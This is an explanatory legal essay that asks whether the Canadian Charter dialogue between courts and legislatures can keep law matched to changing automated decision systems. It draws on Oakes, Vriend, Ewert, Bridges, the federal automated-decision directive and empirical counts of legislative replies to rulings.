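# The Charter dialogue principle as a model for regulating automated systems after court rulings

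## What the dialogue principle says and what applying it to automated systems assumes

In Canadian constitutional law, the dialogue principle is the view that courts and legislatures take turns working out the limits of rights. A court rules that a law breaches the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, Canada's 1982 constitutional bill of rights, and the legislature responds with a new law. If somebody challenges the new law, a later court reviews it and takes the legislature's choices seriously. Legal scholars developed the idea to answer the complaint that it is undemocratic for judges to strike down laws passed by elected representatives.

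The exchange between courts and legislatures might also have a more practical use, which is to keep the law suited to automated systems as they change. Public bodies rely on software to help decide whom to investigate, whom to detain and who receives a benefit. Some of that software changes within months of a court examining it, while statutes usually change far more slowly. Scholars developed the dialogue principle with sign laws, tobacco advertising and search warrants in mind, and applying it to software requires some assumptions that those subjects did not.

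### Rights, limits and the power to strike down laws

The Charter guarantees fundamental freedoms such as expression and religion (section 2), the right to vote (section 3), legal rights including liberty and protection from unreasonable search (sections 7 to 14), equality (section 15), and mobility and language rights. Its force comes from section 52(1) of the Constitution Act, 1982, which ranks the constitution above every other law and invalidates any law to the extent that it conflicts with the constitution. Courts use this provision to strike down laws. The Department of Justice Canada's *Section 52(1) of the Constitution Act, 1982* explains that someone challenging an official's unconstitutional action, rather than the law behind it, seeks a remedy under section 24(1) instead.

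Section 1 of the Charter allows a legislature to limit Charter rights if the limit is reasonable, has a basis in law, and the government can justify it in a free and democratic society. If the limit meets these conditions, the law stays in force. According to Department of Justice Canada's official guide, *Section 1*, a court turns to section 1 only after finding that the law limits a right. The government must then justify the limit on the balance of probabilities, generally with cogent evidence. A rule so vague that it sets no intelligible standard cannot qualify as a justified limit.

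Courts decide whether the government has succeeded by applying the Oakes test, named after a 1986 Supreme Court case. The law's objective must be pressing and substantial, meaning important enough to justify limiting a right. The limit must be rationally connected to that objective. It must also impair the right no more than is reasonably necessary, a requirement called minimal impairment. Finally, the law's benefits must outweigh the harm it does.

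In the case that established the test, police approached David Oakes, a 23-year-old construction worker, outside a tavern in London, Ontario, in 1981 and found eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and $619.45 in cash, according to the legal magazine LawNow. Under the drug statute at the time, a court that found someone in possession would also convict them of intending to traffic unless they could prove otherwise, which reversed the presumption of innocence. Parliament's objective of curbing the drug trade was important enough to pass the first step of the test. But the statute's presumption failed the second step because the Court held that possession of a very small quantity is no rational basis for inferring an intent to sell.

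A law passes the minimal impairment step if it falls within a range of reasonable options, even if a milder law is imaginable. A court will insist on an alternative only if it would achieve the government's objective in a real and substantial way. Under section 33, the notwithstanding clause, a legislature can also keep a law in operation despite the rights in sections 2 and 7 to 15, for renewable periods of up to five years.

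### The objection about democracy and the answer of 1997

Canadian voters cannot elect or remove judges, yet judges can strike down laws passed by elected legislatures. The conventional defence of this power is that everyone, including legislatures, must obey the constitution. In *The Charter Dialogue between Courts and Legislatures*, Peter Hogg and Allison Bushell (1997) found this defence somewhat unconvincing because most constitutional language is broad and vague, which leaves judges a great deal of discretion in deciding what the constitution requires.

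Their own defence began with what happens after the judgment. If a legislature can reverse, modify or avoid a ruling by passing an ordinary law, then it makes sense to describe the relationship as a dialogue, even though one side has to obey the other. The court may force a subject onto the agenda and shape the terms of the new law, but the final decision is still a democratic one. Hogg and Bushell surveyed sixty-five cases in which courts had struck down a law, and found that most of them had led to a legislative reply, that is, to a law passed, amended or repealed in answer to the ruling. (They called these replies "legislative sequels".)

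The article names four features of the Charter that usually leave a legislature room to reply to a court ruling. The most obvious is the override, although by 1997 political resistance had made its use rare outside Quebec. Some rights are themselves qualified. Section 8, for example, forbids only "unreasonable" searches, so a legislature that loses a case can always write a more reasonable search power. After an equality ruling, a legislature can either extend a benefit to the excluded group or reduce it for everyone. Finally, section 1 lets a legislature pursue almost any objective if its means are careful enough. In Hogg and Bushell's reading of the cases, nearly all laws pass the first, second and fourth steps of the Oakes test, and the dispute is nearly always about the third, minimal impairment. A court that finds a law too restrictive has to explain what less restrictive law would have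 passed, which gives the government at least an outline of a replacement.

Hogg and Bushell's fullest example is Quebec's sign law. The province had banned languages other than French on commercial signs. In *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted that protecting French could justify some limit on expression, but held that a total ban went further than necessary and suggested that the province could require French to be predominant. Quebec at first kept the ban for outdoor signs, allowed bilingual signs indoors, and used the override to protect the new law. By the time the override expired in 1993, the issue had become less heated, and the province passed a law allowing other languages on outdoor signs as long as French predominated. A full round of the exchange consists of a challenge, a ruling, a legislative reply and, where it happens, judicial review of the reply. When Hogg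 and Bushell wrote, the sign law had gone through every step except judicial review of the reply, because nobody had challenged the 1993 version.

They also described three situations in which the court does have the last word. The first is when a right is so specific that it leaves no room for limits, as with one of the guarantees of minority-language schooling. The second is when a court rejects the law's objective, not just its means. After the Supreme Court held that the purpose of the federal Lord's Day Act was to compel observance of the Christian Sabbath, Parliament could not pursue that purpose by less restrictive means. The third is when politics prevents the legislature from replacing the law. The Court struck down the abortion provisions of the Criminal Code in 1988 and left open the possibility of a less restrictive law, but the replacement bill failed on a tied vote in the Senate.

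Hogg and Bushell did not count that deadlock against judicial review, because elected politicians had caused it, not judges. This fairly answers the objection that judicial review is undemocratic. But it is much less reassuring to anyone who expects the exchange between courts and legislatures to produce a working rule, because a stalled legislature leaves a gap in the law regardless of who is to blame.

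### How the Supreme Court adopted the idea

The Supreme Court of Canada took up the metaphor a year later, in *Vriend v. Alberta* (1998). An Alberta college had dismissed Delwin Vriend, a laboratory coordinator, in 1991 because he was gay. The provincial human rights commission told him it could not take his complaint because Alberta's anti-discrimination statute did not list sexual orientation as a prohibited ground. The Court held that this omission breached the Charter's guarantee of equality. Alberta failed the first step of the Oakes test because it offered no objective that could justify the omission, and the majority added that the province would have failed the remaining steps too.

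Before turning to the remedy, Justice Frank Iacobucci answered the charge that courts were usurping the role of legislatures. He wrote that Canada's elected representatives had chosen to give courts the task of judicial review when they adopted the Charter. Citing Hogg and Bushell, he described a relationship of mutual accountability in which courts review what legislatures do, and legislatures can respond by passing new legislation or even by using the override. In his view, this had "the effect of enhancing the democratic process, not denying it". He included the executive in the exchange as well as the legislature, which matters for software because an agency can often adopt a new tool without a new statute.

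The remedy fits awkwardly with this passage's endorsement of dialogue, because the Court wrote the new rule itself. The majority read the words "sexual orientation" into Alberta's statute, so the legislature did not need to draft anything, though it could still have responded to the ruling. Justice John Major, who dissented on this point, would have declared the employment provisions invalid and given Alberta a year to respond. He reasoned that the province might prefer a different amendment, an override, or even no human rights statute at all, and that this choice belonged to elected politicians.

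### Replying to a ruling and deserving deference

The dialogue principle combines a descriptive claim with a normative one, and evidence for the first does not establish the second. The descriptive claim is that legislatures reply to rulings. Researchers can test this against the statute books, but the result depends on what they count. Hogg and Bushell counted every legislative action, including bare repeals and amendments that only carried out what the court had suggested. They conceded that some readers would call this compliance rather than dialogue, but answered that a dialogue can end in agreement. Critics still find the exchange one-sided. *Dialogue Theory* (Centre for Constitutional Studies, 2019) summarises their complaint that legislatures often redraft a law to reach the same objective and that, because of the override, nothing guarantees they will follow judicial advice.

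The normative claim is that later courts should give weight to the legislature's reply. Parliament's response to *R. v. Daviault* (1994) shows why this claim needs its own argument. The Supreme Court had held that a man accused of sexual assault could raise a defence of extreme drunkenness. After public anger, Parliament removed the defence for violent offences in 1995, enacting almost unchanged the propositions that the Court had rejected. It added a long preamble about the link between intoxication and violence against women and children. The law counts as a reply in a survey of legislative replies, but whether a court should defer to it depends on whether Parliament offered new reasons and evidence or only repeated its side of the argument more forcefully.

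In *Sharpening the Dialogue Debate*, Kent Roach uses the term "second look cases" for cases like these, in which a court judges a law passed in reply to an earlier ruling. The normative claim has practical consequences in these cases. In *The Supreme Court of Canada, Charter Dialogue, and Deference*, Rosalind Dixon writes that dialogue offers a promising middle path between judicial and legislative supremacy for people who worry about the democratic legitimacy of Charter review. The official account of the law is less favourable to dialogue. The Department of Justice Canada, relying on a 2007 Supreme Court judgment about tobacco advertising, states that the fact that a law is Parliament's response to a ruling counts neither for nor against deference.

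If that is right, a redrafted law deserves no deference just because it is a redraft. It can still receive deference on the same grounds as any other law, for example because the legislature had to weigh conflicting social science evidence or find a complex response to a difficult social problem. This weaker version of the normative claim may be more useful for software, because a legislature that has studied how a system behaves and drafted the law accordingly can present that work to a court.

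### How an automated system changes after a ruling

An automated system is software that makes, recommends or materially informs decisions about people. The term covers both simple scoring tools whose formula never changes and AI models that developers replace several times a year. It also covers a program that ranks files for a caseworker, who then decides which families to visit.

Suppose a court has examined a police force's face-matching software and ruled on the law that permits it. The developer may then retrain the model on new examples, so that the same photograph produces a different list of matches. The vendor may issue an update that replaces the model or lowers the score at which the software reports a match, and the police may not know exactly what has changed. The force may connect new data, such as driving-licence photographs, where it used to search only arrest photographs.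 Or it may start scanning crowds at demonstrations with software it bought to identify robbery suspects.

These changes do not all have the same legal weight. If retraining only lowers the error rate, the court's reasoning still holds, although a model that makes fewer errors overall can still make more of them about one group, which raises a question of equality. Connecting the licence photographs exposes most of the adult population to a search without changing the matching code. New data and new uses change who bears the burden and for what purpose, both of which the Oakes test examines directly. How often a vendor releases a new version is therefore a poor measure of the problem.

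Some systems hardly change. A risk score that adds up points for a person's age and previous convictions can keep the same weights for years. Such tools can still do harm, and CBA National Magazine's *Forty-four years of the Charter* (2026), a commentary on AI in the justice system, warns that algorithms used in risk assessment or sentencing may reflect systemic biases. But a fixed score poses no special timing problem, because the tool the court examined is still in use when the legislature replies. The ordinary exchange between court and legislature therefore has as good a chance of working as it does with a sign law. For the same reason, success with a fixed score would be weak evidence that the exchange can cope with a system whose data and uses keep growing.

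### The proposal as five premises

Applied to automated systems, the dialogue principle is that successive court rulings and legislative replies can keep the law matched to a system as the system changes. This application is a reconstruction from the dialogue literature; neither Hogg and Bushell nor the judges in *Vriend* proposed using the principle to govern software. The application depends on five premises.

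1. The ruling reaches a rule that a legislature can redraft.
2. The legislature replies.
3. The reply arrives while it still fits the system.
4. A later court can judge the reply on evidence about the system as it now is.
5. Each round leaves the rule better informed.

The first premise is easy to take for granted because Hogg and Bushell chose cases in which a court had struck down a law. They noted that a successful challenge to a police officer's action strikes down no law and often starts no dialogue. But such a challenge sometimes exposes a gap that the legislature wants to fill. For instance, Parliament created a warrant for electronic surveillance in 1993 after the Supreme Court ruled against secret recordings by police and their informers. A successful challenge involving software might or might not strike down a law, depending on whether the fault lies in a statute or in how an agency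 set up its tool.

The second premise extends the descriptive claim to automated systems. Legislatures' good record of replying to court rulings on dental advertising and tax searches is some reason to expect them to reply to rulings on software, but not a guarantee. The abortion case shows that a legislature can want to act and still fail.

Nothing in the 1997 argument corresponds to the third premise. Quebec took five years to adopt the Court's suggestion about signs, but the delay did not make the law's wording outdated, because shop signs in 1993 were much the same as in 1988. When a system keeps changing, a legislature can respond quickly by parliamentary standards, follow the judgment fully, and still pass a law that describes software that no longer exists.

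The fourth premise concerns proof. The government carries the burden under section 1, so it needs evidence about the system in use on the day of the hearing. Department of Justice Canada already advises officials to start gathering evidence while they develop a policy and to keep monitoring for as long as the provision lasts, which is sensible for software too. Other points in the guide are harder to satisfy. The government should be able to make the evidence public, but a vendor may regard how its product works as a trade secret. Courts also judge a law by the objective it had when the legislature adopted it, and they accept some shift in emphasis over time but not a new purpose. If an agency has put an old tool to a new use, the legislature may therefore never have had an objective that could justify that use.

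The fifth premise is the most demanding. For the proposal to work, each round has to add knowledge that the next draft keeps. A legislature could reply promptly to every ruling and still only swing between one bad rule and another. Hogg and Bushell's history of tax searches gives a successful example. In the mid-1980s courts struck down a search power under the Income Tax Act because the minister, not a judge, issued the warrants and because the statute did not adequately state the grounds for them. Parliament amended the Act in 1986 to fix both defects. In 1993 the Supreme Court struck down the amended power as well, because judges now issued the warrants but had no discretion to refuse one in exceptional circumstances. Parliament then corrected that. The 1993 ruling concerned a smaller defect, in a statute that already incorporated the earlier rulings.

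But it took about a decade, and taxpayers lived under a defective search power for much of that time. When a law is improved in rounds, people have to live under each faulty version until it is fixed. In *Vriend*, Alberta argued that a legislature may extend protection step by step. Iacobucci rejected the argument, writing that groups with a history of discrimination could not be expected to wait patiently while governments moved toward reform. The Supreme Court has since allowed some latitude, including delay, to legislatures that set up wide-ranging and pioneering schemes to protect constitutional rights, but only if the government acts with reasonable diligence and the delay has an end. A government that defends an imperfect rule for an automated system as a stage in learning would have to fit that exception or justify the rule as it stands.

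## Which rulings on automated systems call for an answer from a legislature

Many disputes about software never lead to a ruling on a law that a legislature could redraft. Sometimes the defendant is a company that has no duties under the Charter. In other cases the fault lies in how an agency used its tool, which the agency can correct without a new law.

### Whom the Charter binds

Section 32 applies the Charter to Parliament, the provincial legislatures and the federal, provincial and territorial governments, but not to private companies. The Department of Justice Canada's *Section 32(1)* quotes a 1990 Supreme Court judgment describing this exclusion as deliberate. According to the judgment, nobody really knows why the drafters made that choice, but a possible explanation is that bills of rights have historically targeted government because it can make rules and enforce them against individuals.

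For this purpose, "government" includes police forces, municipalities and Ontario's public school boards as well as ministries. These bodies must comply with the Charter even in dealings that would otherwise look private or commercial. A private body that carries out a specific government programme must also comply, but only in that work. If a province hired a company to run the software that decides who qualifies for a disability benefit, the Charter would apply to those decisions, but not to the company's sales to other customers.

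A company does not become government because it receives public money or is heavily regulated. Cooperating with the police does not make it government either, unless it would have acted differently without the state's involvement. A vendor that builds a face-matching program for the general market and licenses it to a police force therefore probably has no Charter duties of its own, but the police force does, whichever company wrote the program.

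### Who has to answer an adverse ruling

When a court rules against a public body's use of an automated system, whether the legislature needs to respond depends on whether the fault lies in the statute or in the body's conduct. Suppose a statute lets police search every driving-licence photograph without a warrant. If a court strikes that provision down, only the legislature can replace it. But if the statute just gives police a general power to investigate crime, and the force has set up its software badly, the court's order concerns the force's conduct and the force has to respond. Agencies often run software under general powers that predate it, so the agency is more likely than the legislature to have to respond.

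A company that builds or uses an automated system can bring a Charter challenge against a statute that restricts it, because the Charter applies to acts of the legislature. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, challenged Alberta's privacy law this way. If the government loses such a case, the legislature has to reply, as legislatures did in the sign and advertising cases on which Hogg and Bushell built their theory. However, the company chooses what to argue about, so the court has to decide whether the law restricts the company too much, and the people whose photographs or records the system processes may have no part in the case.

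A person harmed by a private automated system usually has no Charter claim. A tenant rejected by a landlord's screening software must rely on an ordinary statute, such as a human rights code, or on the common law. Courts can adjust the common law to fit Charter values, but the Department of Justice Canada stresses that this does not give private parties Charter rights against each other. A landlord who loses in court responds by paying damages or changing the software. If a common law rule is at fault, the court can change it without waiting for a legislature.

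*Vriend* offers a way around this obstacle, because the Charter challenge there was to the human rights statute, not the college. The tenant could try a similar challenge if a protective statute already existed and unequally excluded some group.

### *Ewert*: five risk scores and a prisoner they may not fit

A serious problem with a public body's tools does not always require the legislature to redraft a law, as the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) shows. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He challenged five assessment tools used by the Correctional Service of Canada, the federal prison service. The Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised scores psychopathy, and staff also used it to judge the risk of reoffending. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex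 Offender Risk Appraisal Guide assess the risk of violent reoffending. The Static-99 estimates the probability of sexual and violent reoffending, and the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender is used alongside treatment for sex offenders.

These tools use fixed scoring schemes and do not learn from new data, so the software did not change faster than the law in this case. The prison service had considered results from some of them when it decided on Ewert's security classification, his requests for escorted absences and whether to recommend him for parole.

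Ewert argued that the tools' developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people, and that no research confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. His expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools were more likely than not to show some cross-cultural variance, meaning that their accuracy would change with a person's cultural background. He could not say whether the effect would be small and tolerable or profound. A 2013 study found that the psychopathy checklist predicted reoffending among Indigenous offenders, but Hart discounted it, partly because the sample was small. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified that the tools were valid and free of cultural bias, but the trial judge found her evidence of little help.

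The judge also found that the prison service had known of the concern since 2000 but had done no research on these tools to settle it. He ruled for Ewert under both the prisons statute and section 7 of the Charter, which protects liberty and security of the person. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed both rulings because Ewert had not shown that the tools produced, or were likely to produce, false results.

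The Supreme Court restored the finding under the prisons statute by seven to two. Section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this required only good record-keeping. Justice Richard Wagner, writing for the majority, replied that Parliament had written "any information", and that a risk score is information about an offender in the ordinary sense. The government had also defended the tools as an objective check on biased clinical judgement, but Wagner thought this strengthened the case for checking their accuracy.

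Ewert therefore had to prove that the service had failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the scores were wrong, not that they were wrong. The service had studied other tools after similar concerns arose and had stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, so research was evidently possible. Section 4(g) of the same Act, which requires the service to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people, strengthened the conclusion. The two dissenting judges shared the concern about the service's inaction but read section 24(1) as a record-keeping rule and thought Ewert should have sought review of particular decisions.

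All nine judges rejected the Charter claims. To show that using the tools was arbitrary under section 7, Ewert had to prove that it had no rational connection to the aim of predicting reoffending. A tool can be less accurate for one group and still be connected to that aim, and Hart's evidence showed only that the tools' accuracy for Indigenous prisoners was uncertain. The equality claim under section 15 failed for a similar reason. The evidence showed that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but not that they overstated those prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment.

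Ewert won his statutory claim because the service's failure to investigate the tools was itself a breach of the statute. His Charter claims failed because the same lack of research left him without the proof he needed, which the service was far better placed than a prisoner to produce. Because he established no limit on a Charter right, the government never had to defend the tools under the Oakes test.

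The remedy was a declaration that the service had breached its duty. It did not cancel any decision about Ewert or restore the trial judge's order against using the scores. Wagner wrote that if the service wanted to keep using the tools, it had to at least research whether, and by how much, their accuracy differed for Indigenous offenders. Depending on the results, it might then have to change how it used them or stop using them. Parliament did not need to change its statute, which already contained the right duty.

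### What the prison service did afterwards

The service had promised research before. Ewert filed his first grievance in April 2000, and in June 2005 the service closed the matter by telling him it was reviewing its assessment tools. Two courts then dismissed his application for judicial review, partly because that review was under way. At the later trial, there was no evidence that the service had ever finished it. The courts had in effect given weight to a promised review with no proven result, and this delayed Ewert by several years.

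After the 2018 judgment, the Correctional Service of Canada worked with an independent health technology agency to assess the five tools, according to the service's *Response to the 46th annual report of the Correctional Investigator*. The agency found that all five had moderate to high predictive accuracy, although there was a gap in recent research on the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide. The service also reminded its health professionals to take cultural factors into account and developed guidance on Indigenous social history, which covers both a prisoner's own circumstances and historical injustices such as dispossession.

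The question in *Ewert* was about accuracy for one group, so overall accuracy does not settle it. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* addressed it more directly, using records of 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white men convicted of sexual crimes. For the Static-99R, a revised version of one of Ewert's five tools, the researchers checked whether men who reoffended had scored higher than men who did not. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Over ten years, the AUC was 0.66 for Indigenous men and 0.72 for white men. The researchers also found that the tool's predicted rate of reoffending for Indigenous men closely matched the actual rate. They concluded that the evidence justified using the tool. They did not support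 using a related tool, the Static-2002R, which overestimated reoffending among Indigenous men, though the ten-year comparison included only 101 of them.

This evidence shows why a single verdict on "risk tools" would be too crude. But the men in the study had all been classed as high-risk or high-need, so it cannot show how the tool performs across the whole prison population. The prison service also commissioned a broader review, which covered 91 studies of 22 tools. According to the federal prison ombudsman, in the Office of the Correctional Investigator's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024), most of the tools met at least a minimum standard of validity, but the majority predicted less well for Indigenous people. Two tools the service developed itself were among the least accurate for them.

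The ombudsman sharply criticized the service because, six years after the judgment, there was still no validated tool developed for or by Indigenous peoples and no timetable for one. A project with the University of Regina had stalled because of changes in the research team and difficulty engaging Indigenous communities. The ombudsman also wrote that the service had never responded publicly to *Ewert*, which is hard to reconcile with the service's published reply describing its review of the five tools. It would be fairer to say that the service had done some of the research but had changed little about how it assesses prisoners.

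The service also had a problem with the Custody Rating Scale, a tool that was not part of the case. It uses the scale to help set every new prisoner's security level. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Systemic Barriers* (2022) found that the service had last validated the scale in 2012 and had never validated it for Black prisoners. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2023) found that the scale still predicted outcomes for Indigenous men. According to the Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025), related studies reached the same conclusion for other groups, and the service was developing a guidance tool to help staff consider Indigenous social history and prisoners' strengths.

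A reply that dealt only with the scoring tool, even one that made the score valid, would not have removed the disparities that the auditors found, because staff often overrode the result. They did so in 30% of security assessments. When the scale recommended minimum security, staff moved 46% of Indigenous men to a higher level, against 33% of non-Indigenous prisoners. For women the figures were 53% and 27%. Policy required staff to consider whether culturally appropriate options could reduce the risk, but they had not done so in any of the 20 files the auditors examined in which staff had raised an Indigenous prisoner's level.

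Parliament amended the prisons statute in June 2019, a year after the judgment in *Ewert*. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada explains that staff may no longer consider the background factors affecting Indigenous prisoners in a risk assessment unless those factors could lower the risk. The amendment governs how staff use a prisoner's history and does not require anyone to test a scoring tool. The agency, not Parliament, responded on the point the Court decided, although a survey that counted every later amendment might record this one as a legislative reply.

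### *Bridges*: facial recognition without enough rules

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), English judges found that the police force had similarly failed to test a tool, and that there was a gap in the rules for using it. The force had been trialling live facial recognition, in which cameras scanned passers-by and software compared each face with a watchlist of several hundred people. If there was no match, the system deleted the person's biometric data almost immediately. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained that the cameras had scanned him in a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018.

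British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can rule that a public body has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Under the Convention, any interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law", which means accessible rules must limit officials' discretion. The police relied on their common law powers, data protection legislation, a government code on surveillance cameras and their own policies. The Court of Appeal held that these left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras.

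The force had also breached its statutory equality duty because it had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused for commercial reasons to disclose its training data. The judges found that understandable, but held that it did not relieve the police of their duty. As in *Ewert*, the claimant won on this point without proving the tool was biased. Bridges lost his argument that the scanning was disproportionate because its effect on him had been slight.

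The judgment did not require a new statute. The court treated local police policies as part of the legal framework, so better policies could fill the gap. South Wales Police accepted the ruling and revised its policies. The government amended the national camera code, and the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, issued national guidance in 2022. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police also had the National Physical Laboratory test the software. In 2023 the laboratory reported no statistically significant difference in false matches by race or sex at the stricter match setting the police used. It found more false matches for Black people at lower settings, which a police force could choose to use.

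Legislation was much slower. A House of Lords committee called for a clear statutory basis in early 2024, and the government consulted on a new legal framework from December 2025 to February 2026, more than five years after the judgment. By then police had new policies, a revised code and test results, but there was still no dedicated statute.

### Challenging one decision and setting rules for all of them

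The declaration in *Ewert* left every decision about him in force. To overturn one, he would have needed judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official's decision was lawful and reasonable. Since *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court's leading case on judicial review, judges have looked for intelligible reasons that justify the result. If the decision affects Charter rights, the official must also balance those rights proportionately against the aims of the statute. A successful applicant usually gets a new decision from the same agency.

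A ruling on a single decision can help the person concerned, but the agency may still use the same tool on others. The court may also give the tool little scrutiny. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), the Federal Court reviewed the refusal of a work permit by an officer who had used Chinook, a program that organises immigration files. The judge asked whether the officer's decision was reasonable and did not treat the use of the software as decisive. A legislature can learn almost nothing from such a case about how the software works.

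The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees government management, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 to set general rules for federal departments. Before a department launches a system that makes or assists administrative decisions, it must complete an impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. The department's duties grow with the level and include outside review, notice to the people affected, an explanation of the decision and, at the two highest levels, a human who makes the final decision. Departments must also test their data for unintended bias.

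Because the directive is a policy, the Treasury Board can change it without a vote in Parliament. It did so in 2023, when it extended the directive to systems used for the government's internal services and added further safeguards against bias, and again in 2025. Parliament could not easily amend a statute at that pace. But a later cabinet could weaken the directive just as quickly, and the directive does not bind provincial agencies or local police. As first issued, it covered only systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, which would have excluded tools as old as those in *Ewert*.

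### Whether an agency's reply can stand in for a legislature's

There are strong practical reasons to leave the reply to an agency. An agency can retest a system after an update, change a match setting or withdraw a tool within days. In *Ewert*, the Court required research, which Parliament could order but not carry out. An agency's reply has some democratic basis too. Elected politicians wrote the duty that the prison service breached in *Ewert*, and ministers answer to Parliament for the agencies they oversee. Iacobucci's account of the dialogue in *Vriend* also gave the executive a part.

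Still, an agency that can act quickly may not do so. Ewert complained in 2000 about tools that had hardly changed by 2024, when the ombudsman was still pressing for results. No election or parliamentary vote forced a change, and prisoners have little political influence. South Wales Police responded faster, but it had a reason to fix the problem because a court had ruled against a trial it wanted to continue.

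Hogg and Bushell defended judicial review on the ground that elected representatives make the final decision. That defence is harder to apply when a police force rewrites its watchlist policy, because there may be no public debate or recorded vote, and the officials who write the limits also benefit from loose ones. A later court might respect their technical knowledge, but it would have no decision by elected representatives to defer to. The policy's form also matters, because section 1 requires limits on rights to have a basis in law. In a 2009 case about advertisements on Vancouver buses, the Supreme Court accepted that a public body's policy can supply that basis if it is binding, general, accessible and precise. Informal internal guidance does not meet that requirement.

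A ruling calls for an answer from the legislature when it strikes down a statute, whether the statute authorises a public system or restricts a private one. Most disputes between private parties do not call for one, nor do cases like *Ewert*, where an agency has not followed a sound law. When the law contains too little detail, the need for legislation depends on how much the judges insist that the legislature decide for itself. The English court accepted police policies as enough to fix the problem, but Germany's Constitutional Court, ruling on automated police data analysis in 2023, required the legislature to set the essential limits.

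## How often and how fast legislatures reply to rulings

Dialogue between courts and legislatures can work for software only if legislatures reply when a court strikes down a law, and do so soon enough that the new law still fits the system in use. Canadian scholars have counted these replies since 1997. Their counts of how often legislatures act differ less than their arguments suggest. They disagree mainly about how many of those actions qualify as dialogue.

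### The 1997 count

Hogg and Bushell studied every Supreme Court decision that had struck down a law under the Charter, along with important lower-court rulings that never reached the Supreme Court. They drew most of the cases from Hogg's own textbook on constitutional law. For each ruling, they searched the statutes and regulations for any reply, including use of the override. They did not try to trace cases where a government discussed a ruling and decided not to act.

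Legislatures replied to 52 of the 65 rulings (80%). They amended or replaced the law in 44 cases and simply repealed it in seven. The total number of rulings sometimes appears as 66, as in a passage quoted in *Dialogue Theory, Judicial Review, and Judicial Supremacy* (Mathen, 2007), because the Quebec sign ruling drew both an override and a later amendment.

| When the legislature replied | Rulings | Share of all 65 |
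|---|---|---|
| Before the final ruling | 11 | 17% |
| Within two years | 28 | 43% |
| After two to five years | 9 | 14% |
| After more than five years | 4 | 6% |
| No reply found | 13 | 20% |

Hogg and Bushell called the response generally prompt, because 39 of the 52 replies came within two years. The 39 include the 11 that came before the final ruling, usually while the case was still under appeal. At least one of these was not a reply, because Parliament repealed the provisions for indefinite sentences for "habitual criminals" in 1977, five years before the Charter existed, and an Ontario court ruled against such sentences only in 1983.

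Excluding those 11 cases leaves 54 final rulings against laws that the legislature had not yet changed. Legislatures replied to 28 of them, about half, within two years. This figure is a better guide for someone who has just won a case about software and wants to know when the law will change, though it leaves out the years of litigation before the ruling. Writers on this subject also use "prompt" loosely. Hogg and Bushell used it for Parliament's new warrant for electronic surveillance, which came in 1993, three years after the Supreme Court's ruling.

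Legislatures tended to move faster when a ruling took away a power that the government wanted back. All nine rulings that struck down search powers under section 8 drew a reply, six of them within two years or before the final ruling and the other three within five years. Police conduct could prompt equally quick action. In *R. v. Feeney* (1997), the Supreme Court held that an officer had breached the Charter by entering a murder suspect's home to arrest him. Parliament created a warrant for such entries the same year, with an exception for emergencies, as Hogg and Thornton (1999), in *Reply to "Six Degrees of Dialogue"*, recount. (Thornton is Allison Bushell's later surname.)

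The longest delays came where other people could obey the ruling without a new statute. The presumption about drug trafficking that the Court struck down in *Oakes* in 1986 stayed in the statute until Parliament replaced the whole act in 1996. Parliament could wait because prosecutors and judges had stopped applying the presumption. Quebec took nine years to rewrite its rules on English-language schooling, but its school boards had to admit the children immediately. An agency that loses a case about its software can often comply by itself too, and once it does, the legislature has little reason to hurry.

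Delay does more harm when nobody else can fill the gap a ruling leaves. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down federal restrictions on political leafleting in airports, but new regulations did not follow until 1995. The transport department acknowledged that in the meantime it had no effective way to regulate vendors and service providers in the terminals, which led to chaos and even physical confrontations.

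### A recount with a narrower definition

In *Six Degrees of Dialogue* (1999), Manfredi and Kelly, two political scientists at McGill University, objected both to the choice of cases and to the idea that every reply is dialogue. They dropped the lower-court rulings because a higher court might reverse them and make the reply pointless. They also merged rulings that a legislature had answered with a single statute, because one new drug law had been counted several times. This left 36 cases.

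Manfredi and Kelly then sorted the cases by what the legislature had done, and counted a response as genuine dialogue only if the legislature amended the offending section after the Supreme Court's decision. This happened in 12 cases, or 33%. In the other 24, the legislature had acted before the Court ruled (five cases), repealed a section (five), replaced a whole Act (six) or not replied (seven), and in one the Court itself had rewritten the law. They call it "Charter ventriloquism" when a legislature merely deletes what judges dislike.

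The fall from 80% to 33% comes almost entirely from a narrower definition of legislative action. If repeals, replacements and early amendments count, legislatures acted in 28 of the 36 cases, or 78%. The recount therefore does little to weaken the claim that legislatures usually respond.

The narrower category is also a doubtful measure of independence. It depends on whether a legislature amends a section or replaces an Act, which is mostly a matter of drafting. It excludes the Tobacco Act of 1997 because Parliament replaced the whole statute, although Parliament made real choices in it, such as banning lifestyle advertising while letting companies give product information to adult smokers. It includes Quebec's change to its school rules, where the province had no lawful alternative, and the second tax-search amendment, which corrected the one defect the Court had identified.

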